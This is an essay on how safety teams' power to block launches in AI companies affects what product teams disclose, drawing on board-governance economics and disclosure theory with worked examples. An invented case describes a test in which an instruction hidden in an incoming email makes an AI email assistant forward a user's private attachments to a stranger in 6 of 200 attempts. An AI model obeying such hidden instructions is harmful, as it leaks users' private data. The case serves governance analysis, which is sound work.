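# How policing by safety teams affects what product teams tell them in AI companies

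## What safety teams do in AI companies and what they need to be told

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually employ people to judge whether a model or product is safe enough to build and release. Their titles vary (responsible AI, AI ethics, trust and safety, risk), and "safety team" here covers all of them. The "product team" builds and ships the model or product, and the company judges the team mainly on whether it does so.

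Safety teams seldom build what they assess, so they depend on the product team for much of what they know, from the launch date to last night's test results. A common claim is that product teams stop telling a safety team things once it acts as an enforcer. If that is true, the most obvious way to strengthen a weak safety team, giving it the power to stop a launch, would also mean that product teams tell it less.

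These teams are fairly new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do such work, the earliest from 2019. In the older studies, individual enthusiasts mostly improvised the work. From about 2023, researchers increasingly found specialist posts, checklists and internal audits. Companies still tend to give the work lower priority than the rest of AI development, as more than 120 of the studies report.

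### Who builds, who reviews and who decides

Many companies now run a release review, a check that a product must pass before launch. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) collected accounts of these reviews from 26 AI ethics staff at eight technology companies. Where the procedure was well established, the product team wrote up the risks it foresaw and its test scores, and safety staff and senior leaders read the file. The safety staff then listed the changes needed before launch and those that could wait for a later version. Even so, the product side usually made the final decision.

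Those interviews date from 2023, and the companies mostly sold business software or ran social networks. Outsiders know less about who decides at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and often could not tell who had the final say or a veto.

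### The three lines model

The three lines model, a standard in other industries, divides this kind of work among the people who run the business, the people who oversee its risks, and independent internal auditors. It probably took shape around the turn of the century and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, especially among banks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what the model would look like in an AI company.

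The first line builds the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, it consists of research leads and product managers, and above them an executive such as the chief technology officer. For example, the lead of a chatbot project is doing first-line work when they train the model further on a carefully chosen dataset so that it gives fewer harmful answers.

The second line helps the first line manage risk, and monitors and challenges how well it does so. Schuett puts the risk management team here, with legal and compliance staff. A second-line specialist might show the chatbot team how to attack its own safety filter, and months later count the incidents the filter missed.

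Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management and reports to the board of directors. An auditor at the chatbot company might hire outsiders to attack the finished model, to check whether the first two lines had missed anything. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) distinguishes risk staff from auditors by what each tells the board. The chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that assessment.

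In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the standard version, reissued it on 8 July 2026 with boards as the main audience, according to its *Statements of Position*. AI companies fit the model loosely at best, and seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for the role of internal audit in their policies.

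Sources disagree about which line a safety team belongs to. Schuett (2022) observes that technical safety, ethics and governance staff rarely think of themselves as risk managers, and advises companies not to give them second-line duties. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) instead lists the technical safety team in the second line, alongside legal and security, and has that line report to the board or its risk committee. The second line seems closer to what safety teams do when they review a launch, even if they don't call themselves risk managers.

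Safety teams are also in an awkward position because the second line has two jobs. In an advisory role, a safety team helps others find and fix problems but has no power over their decisions. In a policing role, it checks their work against rules and can block it, escalate it to more senior people, or impose penalties. The same person may do both in one afternoon. Under the current text, as Mims (2026) summarises it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, second-line staff should support the first line while staying separate enough to spot patterns. How well they can do this depends on what information reaches them. Schuett cites a criticism from earlier research on the model that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

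### What a safety team has to know

A safety team that reviews a launch needs at least the following.

- Launch dates. With three months' notice it can ask for new training data. With a week's notice it can ask for a word filter. One product manager who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues tried to keep track of product teams' launch schedules and found that they sometimes kept release dates quiet.
- Planned features, and who will use them. An assistant that drafts emails poses one set of risks, and an assistant that also sends them poses a larger one.
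- Test results, bad ones included, and some idea of which tests nobody ran. The people who train a model often run many of the tests on it too, and Schuett points out that their incentive to ship may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result.
- Access to the system as users will meet it. One of Ahlawat's interviewees described product teams that offered only a test connection that behaved differently from the live product, so that auditing the real thing meant writing scripts to scrape it.
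- Records of how the system works: which data went in, which other products rely on it, who looks after it now.
- Incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Nobody outside complains about it, so the product team may be the only witness.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors need into four kinds. The same categories work for safety teams. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows what the company intends. Procedural information covers how the controls should work. Operational information, from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, shows how staff behave in practice, including where they bypass the rules. Technical information consists of logs, evaluation results and the model itself. A reviewer who gets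 only structural and procedural information can confirm that a sensible policy exists, but not whether anyone follows it.

For the claim about policing, though, the route matters more than the kind. Information can reach a safety team in three ways.

Voluntary disclosure is information that a product team shares with the safety team without having to, such as a message asking it to look at something odd. It can cover anything, including vague worries that wouldn't fit on a form, and it can stop without anyone noticing.

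Compelled disclosure is the information a rule requires the product team to hand over, such as the risk assessment in a release review. It covers only what the rule's author thought to ask for, and a team in a hurry can fill in a form correctly but with little detail. Outside law also compels some disclosure. Stelling and colleagues describe two examples. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Both require the company to disclose information to outsiders, but neither requires an engineer to tell the safety team anything.

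Observed information is what a safety team gets from logs, monitors or direct access, without anyone telling it. Getting it depends much less on the product team's goodwill, and automated collection means fewer requests for that team. But somebody has to build the monitoring and review what it collects, and a log of what a system did contains little about what its builders suspected. Security is also a concern. Gomez and colleagues rate technical information as the most sensitive of their four kinds, because a thief could do great harm with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and they suggest tiered or time-limited access.

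### A product lead, two weeks before launch

An invented case shows how the three routes can fail together. A product lead's small team is building an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The release review is in four days and launch is in fourteen. An engineer on the team runs a test that no rule requires, hiding an instruction in an incoming message. In 6 of 200 attempts, the assistant follows the instruction and forwards the user's private attachments to a stranger.

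The review form has fields only for required tests, and this test is not one of them, so the product team is not compelled to disclose the result. The safety team has permission to open the log of the run, but the log is in a folder with several thousand others. In practice, the safety team will learn of the result only if the product lead mentions it.

The product lead could write to the safety team that afternoon. The lead could instead repeat the test on a larger sample first, which is respectable scientific practice but would delay the answer until after the review. The lead could also discuss it with the engineer in person and leave nothing in writing, or cancel the next run and never learn whether the true rate is 3% or 30%. The last three options are forms of withholding, which means failing to pass on relevant information and doesn't require lying. A person can withhold information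 by hiding it, delaying it, leaving it unwritten or never looking for it.

The product lead's decision may depend on what the safety team can do with the news. If the safety team can block the launch, the message might set the product team back a month and leave a mark on its record. If the safety team can only advise, the message might bring a colleague who knows how to fix this sort of fault, and the product lead can still ignore the advice.

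Schuett imagines a worse situation, in which an engineer sees early signs of dangerous behaviour in a model and the research lead, who wants to release it anyway, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The pressure to stay silent then comes from the engineer's own boss, not the safety team.

### The claim in three links

The claim that policing costs information is really a chain of three, and each link can be false.

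First, product teams may not see the safety team as police. They may see it as a source of free expertise or extra paperwork, or hardly be aware of it. They may also fear a purely advisory team that the chief executive listens to more than a team with a formal power to block that nobody has ever used.

Second, product teams share less as a result. This is mainly a claim about cause. A product lead may dislike the safety team's power but still report the email fault, because the team would probably find it anyway and hiding it would look worse than the fault itself. Or the lead may keep quiet for a reason that would apply equally to a team of friendly advisers.

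Third, safety suffers as a result, but only if the missing information would have changed a decision and the safety team could not have obtained it by requiring disclosure or observing the work directly. Even then, a safety team that hears less but can stop a bad launch might prevent more harm than a well-informed team without that power.

Several rival causes of silence compete with the second link.

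- Lack of time: with two weeks to go, writing up a result for another team takes hours that the launch plan has already spent.
- No incentive: when promotions follow launches, a product team gains little by reporting a problem that may delay one.
- Poor records: the person who built a component may have left without documenting it, and then nobody has the answer to give.
- Fear of leaks: an exact description of a weakness is useful to an attacker, so companies have honest reasons to limit who reads it.
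- Fear of lawsuits: a written warning may later turn up as evidence in court, and Schuett expects staff to resist auditors more if the law can hold them personally liable for mistakes.

All five could keep the product lead quiet even if the safety team had no power. So finding a strict safety team that hears little does not, on its own, support the claim. We would also need to know what a gentler team in the same company would have heard, and research on AI companies is poorly suited to showing that. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. Nobody appears to have measured the three links directly inside a frontier AI company, so much of the relevant evidence comes from economics, banking, aviation and medicine.

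People who have thought about the problem tend to take one of three positions. The first is that product teams tell a safety team less when it can block them, so the company should keep the safety team advisory so that the product lead has nothing to lose by sharing information.

The second is the reverse, that product teams tell a safety team what it needs to know only if it has power, because busy people answer those they cannot ignore. The product lead reports the email fault because the launch cannot go ahead without the safety team's approval.

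Under the third position, the power to block a launch stays where it is, but the report goes to different people. The product lead would send the test result to people who cannot punish anyone for it, and someone else would decide whether to launch.

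## The view that a team with power to block is told less

Economists who study company boards have worked out this view most carefully. A board has much the same two jobs as a second-line safety team. It advises the chief executive, and it also monitors and can overrule them. Most of what it knows about the company comes from the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira used a mathematical model to show that a chief executive may forgo good advice, because the facts that would improve it would also help the board to interfere. Shareholders can then do better with a "friendly" board, which is less independent of the chief executive and so is told more.

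### How the game works

A company has to choose among projects that lie along a line, like budgets from small to large. One is best for the shareholders, but nobody knows which. The chief executive has facts that would help to find it, and the board has the experience to interpret them.

In this model, the shareholders first choose a board. The board's independence (I) determines how hard it monitors. Monitoring here means trying to take the choice of project away from the chief executive. The chief executive then either gives the board the facts or withholds them. The board picks the project if it wins control, and otherwise advises the chief executive, who picks it.

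The chief executive's favourite project is always a distance g, called the bias, from the shareholders' favourite. For example, the chief executive might always want a slightly bigger budget. The chief executive also likes being in charge, and loses a benefit worth b if the board takes over.

The bias makes the advice less precise. The board knows that the chief executive will aim too high, so it is tempted to recommend something too low, and the chief executive knows this. The board can therefore credibly indicate only which of N stretches of the line contains the best project, and N falls as the bias grows.

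Without advice, the average squared distance between the project the chief executive picks and the one they would pick if they knew everything is σM². Advice reduces this to σε², so disclosure is worth σM² − σε² to the chief executive.

It also has a price. A board without the facts has only one reason to take over, which is to correct the bias. Once it has the facts it has a second reason, because it can now choose more accurately than a chief executive who relies on rough advice. Disclosure therefore raises the chance of a takeover by I × σε². Each takeover costs the chief executive b, less a small saving of σε², since an informed board at least makes no mistake about the facts. So the chief executive discloses only if

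σM² − σε² ≥ I × σε² × (b − σε²)

The left side is the value of the advice and the right side is the expected cost of the extra interference. Solving for I gives the most independent board that the chief executive will still talk to:

I′ = (σM² − σε²) / (σε² × (b − σε²))

Up to I′ the board learns everything, and above I′ the chief executive shares nothing.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the best project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without advice, the average squared miss, σM², is 1/12, or about 0.083.

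Now let the bias g be 0.05. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)g stays below 1. Three gives 0.6 and four gives 1.2, so N is 3. The board can only point to one of three stretches of the line, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The error that remains after this advice is

σε² = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3 ≈ 0.0093 + 0.0067 ≈ 0.0159

Even this crude advice removes about four fifths of the error, so the chief executive has a good reason to want it.

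The threshold I′ is about 0.85 if control is worth b = 5 to the chief executive, and about 0.42 if it is worth b = 10. The advice is worth about 0.067 in both cases, so a chief executive who values control twice as much will accept only about half the risk of losing it in exchange. The board can therefore be only about half as independent if the chief executive is to keep sharing information with it.

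At an independence of 0.85, disclosure adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a takeover, and at 0.42 it adds about 0.7. These small increases are enough to stop disclosure because control is worth so much more than advice in this example. Both values of b are made up, though, so the thresholds don't show how independent a real board should be. The sudden drop from full disclosure to none also comes from the way the model is set up. In a real company, people would more likely share a little less as the risk grew.

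### When a board that hears nothing is still best

Adams and Ferreira also find, in a less quoted result, that shareholders can be best off with a fully independent board even though the chief executive tells it nothing.

A board without the facts can still correct the chief executive's bias, but a friendlier board does less of this, so shareholders who make the board friendlier give up some control to get information. With a bias of 0.05, shareholders clearly gain from this. When the chief executive decides after hearing the board's advice, the average squared distance from the shareholders' best project is about 0.018. It would be 0.083 if the board always took control but knew nothing.

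With a bias of 0.25, N falls to 1. The board's advice then gives the chief executive no information, so the chief executive won't disclose to a board with even a little power. Softening the board would yield no information, so the shareholders might as well have one that restrains the chief executive.

The case for a friendly monitor is therefore strongest when the two sides want nearly the same thing. But people tend to call for a veto when they think a product group's goals have moved far from safety, so the model is a weaker argument against powerful safety teams than it first appears.

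### From the boardroom to a product launch

Adams and Ferreira wrote about boards, so applying their model to a safety team is an analogy. In the case of the email assistant, the product lead corresponds to the chief executive and the safety team to the board. The facts are the result of the engineer's test. The value of control, b, is how much the product lead values deciding when and in what form the assistant launches. The bias is how much more risk the lead would accept than the company would want. Independence is the safety team's freedom and power to block.

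The analogy suggests that the slogan "police get told less" is incomplete, because below the threshold, more power doesn't reduce what a safety team is told. A team that blocks a launch once in several years may be well below the threshold, while one that blocks every month may not be. If so, two teams with the same formal veto could be told very different amounts.

The model fits safety teams poorly in several places. It assumes that the board has useful advice to give. If nobody on the safety team knows how to stop an email assistant from obeying hidden instructions, the product lead gains nothing by disclosing the problem, and removing the team's veto won't change that.

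The chief executive in the model also starts out with the facts, whereas a product lead at an AI company can decide not to run the next test, so nobody learns the result. Policing could do more damage in AI companies than in the model, since a safety team can't later extract information that never existed.

The safety team is better placed than the board in other ways. The board in the model learns only what the chief executive chooses to reveal. A safety team can read logs and demand test results, and its company can punish people for staying silent. This is the main argument of those who want safety teams to have more power. The product lead's boss can also order the lead to report the fault, although Schuett's example of the research lead who threatens an engineer suggests that a boss may instead order silence.

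The biggest difference may be in whom a mistake harms. Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, and they count a project that is too cautious as just as bad as one that is too risky by the same amount. If the email assistant leaks private files, much of the harm falls on its users. A level of friendliness that suits the company's owners could therefore be too high for everyone else.

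Adams and Ferreira also look at companies with separate boards for advising and monitoring. This arrangement is closer to the proposal to send reports to people who cannot punish.

### A chief executive who can ask an AI instead

The threat of interference matters only if the chief executive has some reason to talk to the board. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Ferreira and Li (2025) ask what happens when AI weakens that reason.

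In their model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. The deal's difficulty and the chief executive's ability are both random, so without AI they succeed half the time. When they fail, they can take the deal to the board, which usually knows better. But only a chief executive who has failed would ask, so asking reveals the failure. Someone who has failed once has a one in three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a new hire, so a tough board fires anyone who asks for help. Chief executives will ask only if the shareholders choose a board that sometimes keeps one it ought to replace.

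The chief executive then gets an AI system that can solve some of the problems they can't. It is less capable than the board, but consulting it costs almost nothing and the board never finds out. The better the AI, the less the chief executive gains by going to the board. The chief executive would stop sharing information unless the board became even friendlier, so in the model the shareholders make it friendlier. Chief executives become harder to remove and their pay falls, which leaves them no better off. If the AI ever becomes a better adviser than the board, the chief executive stops consulting the board.

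Giving AI to the directors as well only partly offsets this. AI would have to improve the directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's to reverse it. In this model, AI also makes the chief executive better at assessing deals, so its total effect on the company's value could be positive or negative.

Ferreira and Li don't test this theory with data on boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". These people answered more questions, got them right less often and became more confident. A chief executive who behaved like that would take fewer problems to the board even if the AI's advice was poor.

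Product teams in AI companies seem especially exposed to this, since they have strong AI systems on hand all day. The product lead could have a model find and patch the email fault, and tell no one. The assistant might well be safer, but the safety team would not learn that the fault had existed and couldn't warn another team about to make the same mistake.

In this model, the chief executive stays silent for fear of looking incompetent, rather than for fear of losing control of a decision as in Adams and Ferreira's game. Removing a safety team's veto would help with the fear of losing control, but it might do little about the fear of looking incompetent if the team's opinion of the product lead still reached the people who decide on promotions.

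### When a stronger compliance role does harm

Governments have repeatedly tried to make boards better monitors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules gave independent directors more oversight work after a series of corporate scandals. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, conclude from a model that such rules do harm in the companies where the conflict between chief executive and shareholders is worst.

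In their model, a chief executive with the power to pick directors may want more monitors on the board than the shareholders do, though one might expect such an executive to choose friendly advisers. In that case, a law that strengthens the board's compliance role pushes the company further from what its shareholders would choose.

This is hard to reconcile with Adams and Ferreira's result that board independence is worth most when the chief executive's bias is large. The difference may be partly because shareholders choose the board in their model. In AI companies, it may therefore matter who appoints the head of the safety team. An executive who would rather not discuss a risky design in detail might be content with a safety team that spends its time checking forms.

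Baldenius and Meng also find that chief executives may protect themselves by choosing complex projects that they understand much better than the board does. Shareholders may respond by committing to a board made up mostly of advisers. A product lead could similarly choose a design that only their own engineers can follow, and stricter checking by outsiders might then achieve little.

A later model gives the other side more credit. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2024), in *Biased Boards*, let the board learn in two ways, by talking to the chief executive and by digging through the company's data itself. A friendly board is better at the first. An aggressive board has a stronger incentive to do the second, because it doesn't expect to agree with what it hears. Which is better depends on how much the chief executive knows. If they are well informed, shareholders should lean towards a friendly board,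 and if they aren't, towards an antagonistic one. (Their extreme example of an antagonistic relationship is the OpenAI board that removed the company's chief executive, who soon returned.)

They also predict that boards will be less friendly where directors can gather information more easily. I think this is the most useful result for AI companies. A safety team that can search every test log loses less information when product teams stop talking to it, so it can be tougher. But permission to open the logs isn't enough, as the email test showed.

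### What directors say about being informed

One way to test this is to ask directors themselves. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) reports a survey of everyone living in Sweden who was a director, chief executive or deputy chief executive of a publicly traded company. The survey covered 286 companies, and replies came from 502 directors (about 37% of those asked) and 126 chief executives and deputies (about 30%).

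Directors rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale of 1 to 6. These included statements that management had given them sufficient information about a recent strategic decision, that the chief executive often asked them for advice, and that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy. Directors generally felt well informed, averaging 4.8 on the first statement, and saw themselves more as advisers (4.0) than as monitors (2.5).

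Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. After controls for factors such as company size, industry and the director's experience, each extra point on the advice statement raised the odds of a higher information score by about 24% (coefficient 0.212, z = 2.84, unlikely to be chance). This fits Adams and Ferreira's model.

The survey gives much weaker support to the idea that monitoring goes with hearing less than to the idea that giving advice goes with hearing more. The monitoring result matters more for the claim about policing. Directors who mainly monitored felt slightly less informed, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (−0.085, z = 1.09). It appeared only among directors whose main job was in the same industry as the company, and even there it was borderline.

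Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors were less likely to voice their views (−0.247, z = 3.09) and felt that the chief executive valued their contributions less. Chief executives who thought that their board mostly evaluated management also said that they valued its input less. Some of this may come from the wording of the monitoring statement, though. Directors who agreed with it were saying that they evaluate more than they contribute, which is almost the same as saying that they contribute less.

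Directors who described themselves as friends of the chief executive were much more likely to say that the chief executive asked them for advice. They were no more or less likely to describe themselves as monitors, so by their own account, friendship didn't stop them from checking.

Another result complicates the first position. Directors who said that the board usually made the final decisions on strategy were more likely to report that the chief executive asked for their advice (0.254, z = 2.91), and less likely to call themselves monitors. Adams thinks that boards with control may monitor less to keep the chief executive talking. But chief executives could also be consulting the people who have the final say, as the second position would predict. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

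The study was also a single survey, so it can't show whether advising brings information or whether chief executives both confide in and consult the directors they already trust. The main results held up when Adams corrected for differences between people who replied and people who didn't. A more serious problem is that directors might feel well informed even when the chief executive is hiding a great deal from them. Adams didn't ask the chief executives whether they had shared enough, because she doubted they would admit it if they hadn't.

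### What happens to companies with monitoring-heavy boards

Another approach is to look at results instead of people's opinions. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, used data from 1998 to 2006 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. Boards do much of their monitoring through three committees, which handle audit, pay and director nominations. The researchers called a board's monitoring intense if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of them.

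Such boards became more common, from 48% of S&P 1500 companies in 2000 to 61% in 2011, according to *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, which the same researchers wrote for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

These boards did monitor better. They were quicker to replace a chief executive after poor results, and they allowed less excess pay and less manipulation of reported earnings. The January 2009 working version, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg*, gives the size of these differences, although the published figures may not be the same. It covers 10,636 company-years (one company observed for one year). When a company's share returns fell one standard deviation below average, the chance that its chief executive would leave rose by 3.3 percentage points with a monitoring-heavy board and by 1.2 points with another board. Excess pay was about 4.6 percentage points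 lower with monitoring-heavy boards.

Companies with intensely monitoring boards did worse in areas where a chief executive needs advice. In a sample of 776 acquisitions, the buyer's share price return over the three days around the announcement was about 1.5 percentage points lower if its board monitored intensely, and the deal was nearly 10 percentage points less likely to raise the buyer's share price. Across the whole sample of companies, Faleye and colleagues associated intense monitoring with a 5.4% lower market value, or about $540 million for the average company. They measured value with Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets on paper. Companies with intensely monitoring boards had a q that was 0.113 lower, against an average of 2.10.

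The loss was larger in complicated companies, those with many lines of business, heavy research spending and few physical assets. q was 0.122 lower for a company three quarters of the way up the scale of complexity, but only 0.020 lower for one a quarter of the way up. AI companies would presumably be near the top.

In a 2010 summary of their paper, the researchers also report that companies whose boards focused heavily on monitoring spent less on research and development and received lower-quality patents. They suggest that a chief executive who doesn't see the board as supportive will stick to routine, fairly safe projects.

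Faleye and colleagues counted committee seats and did not measure information, so their results don't confirm that monitoring cuts it off. In the 2009 version, they explain the results mostly by directors' limited time. Directors who devote more of their hours at a company to compliance have fewer left for strategy.

One of their results fits that explanation well. When a board had at least one independent director who sat on none of the three committees, q was higher by 0.086, which nearly offset the 0.097 decrease associated with intense monitoring in the same analysis. Only such directors with more than a year on the board made a clear difference. They may have had time to help, or the chief executive may have found them easier to talk to than the directors who set the chief executive's pay. The data can't show which.

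Cause and effect are uncertain too. A company in trouble may need closer monitoring, in which case the trouble would explain both the busy committees and the low value. Faleye and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each company's later value from its board structure in 1998, or when the company first appeared in the data. They also used a statistical method meant to remove the influence of hidden factors. The result held in both checks, but they acknowledge that they can't completely rule out such problems without a controlled experiment.

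Chen (2008), in *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards*, uses a model to predict that boards that advise more will monitor less well, so managers will serve their own interests more. Chen measured advising by counting the independent directors who were also executives at other companies. A company that turns its safety team into advisers should likewise expect the team to check product teams less well, even if it is told more.

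How bad that trade is depends on what the company wants from the monitor. *Is there a “Dark Side” to Monitoring*, a study of mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2006, links closer monitoring by boards and large shareholders to both smaller losses and smaller gains. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might dislike that, because the occasional great success pays for several failures. But a safety team's main job is to prevent the worst outcomes. If closer monitoring of AI launches had the same effect, a safety team could reasonably accept smaller gains, and perhaps some loss of information, in exchange for fewer disasters.

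## The view that only a team with power is told what it needs

The friendly-board model assumes that the chief executive values the board's advice. A product lead may want only permission to ship, and a safety team that can neither give nor refuse permission has nothing to offer in exchange for information. In Adams's Swedish survey, chief executives more often sought advice from directors whose boards made the final decisions, which hints at this problem. People who hold this view therefore want the safety team to have power, along with rules that make a product team better off sharing information than withholding it.

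### How silence gives a seller away

In 1981 two economists published versions of the same argument, that a sceptical buyer can make a seller reveal even bad news. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about it, but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Being vague doesn't raise the price, so the seller might as well state the number.

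Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so employers will assume 2.9 for anyone who doesn't reveal theirs. Everybody between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades. The remaining students average 2.45, so everybody above 2.45 reveals their grades too. This continues until employers assume that anyone who hasn't revealed their grades has a 2.0.

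A safety team could apply the same reasoning to the email assistant. If the team treats a missing test for hidden instructions as a failed test, a product lead whose assistant fails 3% of the time will want to report that rate so that nobody assumes it is 30%.

But the safety team has to be able to act on its suspicion. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and always buys the same amount, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside as unnatural, because a real buyer would hardly ignore precise information about a product. A safety team without influence over the launch is in much the same position as that buyer, though not by choice, because the same product ships on the same day whatever the team reads.

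This argument seems to contradict the friendly-board model, in which a board with more power gets less information. The main difference is what happens when the informed side withholds information. A chief executive who does so is more likely to stay in charge, but a product lead who withholds a test result under a rule of "no result, no launch" can't ship. So the effect of a veto on disclosure may depend less on how strong the veto is than on whether a product can launch when its team says nothing.

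Unravelling also requires a reviewer with enough time to take in all the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. Similarly, if a release form had room for five test results, the product team would report the best five. The safety team could infer that the other results were no better than the worst of those five, but it wouldn't know how much worse.

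Reporting also has to take little effort. Suppose that test results are spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe), and that reporting one takes effort worth c on the same scale. If teams stay silent below some cut-off T, silent teams average T/2. A team at the cut-off does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. If c is 0.1, teams withhold every result below 0.2. Good and bad results take equally long to write up, but only good ones are worth the effort. Lack of time, one of the rival causes of silence, can therefore lead teams to withhold mostly bad news even if nobody fears the safety team.

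### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Unlike Milgrom's buyer, a safety team often can't tell when something is being concealed, because the product team may not have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the answer now named after all three. Investors don't know whether a manager has any news, and a manager without news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

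Take the same scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that reporting is free. A product team holds a test result with probability p, and otherwise has nothing to show. The silent teams are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all teams have no result, and their products would score 0.5 on average. A further share pT have a result below the cut-off T, and they average T/2. The safety team can only judge a silent team by the average of the whole mixture, and a team exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between that average and its own result:

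T = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

This simplifies to

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0

If product teams have a result half the time (p = 0.5), T is about 0.41, so they withhold the worst 41% of their results. At p = 0.9, they withhold the worst 24%. Silence also becomes stronger evidence of withholding, since about 68% of silent teams are hiding a result at p = 0.9, compared with about 29% at p = 0.5.

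However, the worst results are the last to come out, and a safety team needs those most. At p = 0.99, teams still withhold the worst 9%. For them to withhold only the worst 1%, they would have to have a result about 9,999 times out of 10,000. Scepticism alone will get a safety team many middling results, but probably not the most alarming one in the company.

A company can raise p by making tests mandatory. If every assistant that reads email must be tested for hidden instructions, a product team can no longer innocently explain its silence by saying "we never ran it". A test register, in which a team records each test before running it, does the same for voluntary tests, because the safety team can see that a result exists and ask for it. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye) supports this with a model in which the cut-off falls as investors become more likely to know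 whether a firm has received information. The email test was in a log with several thousand others. A one-line entry in a register ("hidden instructions, 200 attempts, Tuesday") would have made the product lead's silence easy to notice.

The register should record both that a team ran a test and how many attempts it made. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a related trick in finance, where someone with a long trading record full of low returns can pretend to have a shorter one. A product team could similarly report its first hundred attempts and leave out the second hundred.

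Product teams that choose how much to test might do fewer exploratory tests if they know a register lets the safety team see every run. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a model by Henry in which people whose research is hidden may do more of it, to offset the suspicion that they report selectively. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, from *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the person receiving the evidence is always better off not watching the other side gather it. These results are a reason to combine a register with a required minimum of testing, so that a team can't respond to scrutiny by testing almost nothing.

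Real people don't behave quite as the models predict. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, correctly guessed how receivers would act. If the same is true in companies, a new safety team will trust silent product teams too much, and the product teams will know it. The remedy may be for the safety team to check after each launch what the product teams hadn't disclosed.

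Outside the laboratory, managers are sometimes more open than the theory would suggest. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, examined managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings and found a substantial amount of bad news, which the classic models would rule out. They explain it by disclosure costs that differ between firms and that outsiders can't see. A manager with low disclosure costs may reveal a poor forecast that another would hide. Smith mentions other possible reasons, such as wanting a reputation for openness and fearing a lawsuit over news that came out late. A product lead who expects to deal with the same safety team for years may value such a reputation too.

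### Making a report cheaper than silence

A company can also punish silence directly. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much lighter the penalty has to be for people who report themselves.

Suppose someone who has broken a rule and keeps quiet has a 20% chance of being caught and given a penalty of 100. The average penalty for silence is then 0.2 × 100 = 20, so a person who cares only about averages will report if the penalty for reporting is 20 or less. Someone who dislikes risk would accept a penalty slightly above 20 to avoid the uncertainty.

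A penalty of 20 for reporting deters people as much as before, because those deciding whether to break the rule expect to face a penalty of 20 on average whether they report or not. Enforcement takes less work, because nobody has to investigate those who have already confessed. Suppose 30 of 100 product teams have broken a rule, and the safety team examines one team in five. Without self-reporting, it examines 20 teams. If all 30 report, it examines a fifth of the other 70, which is 14.

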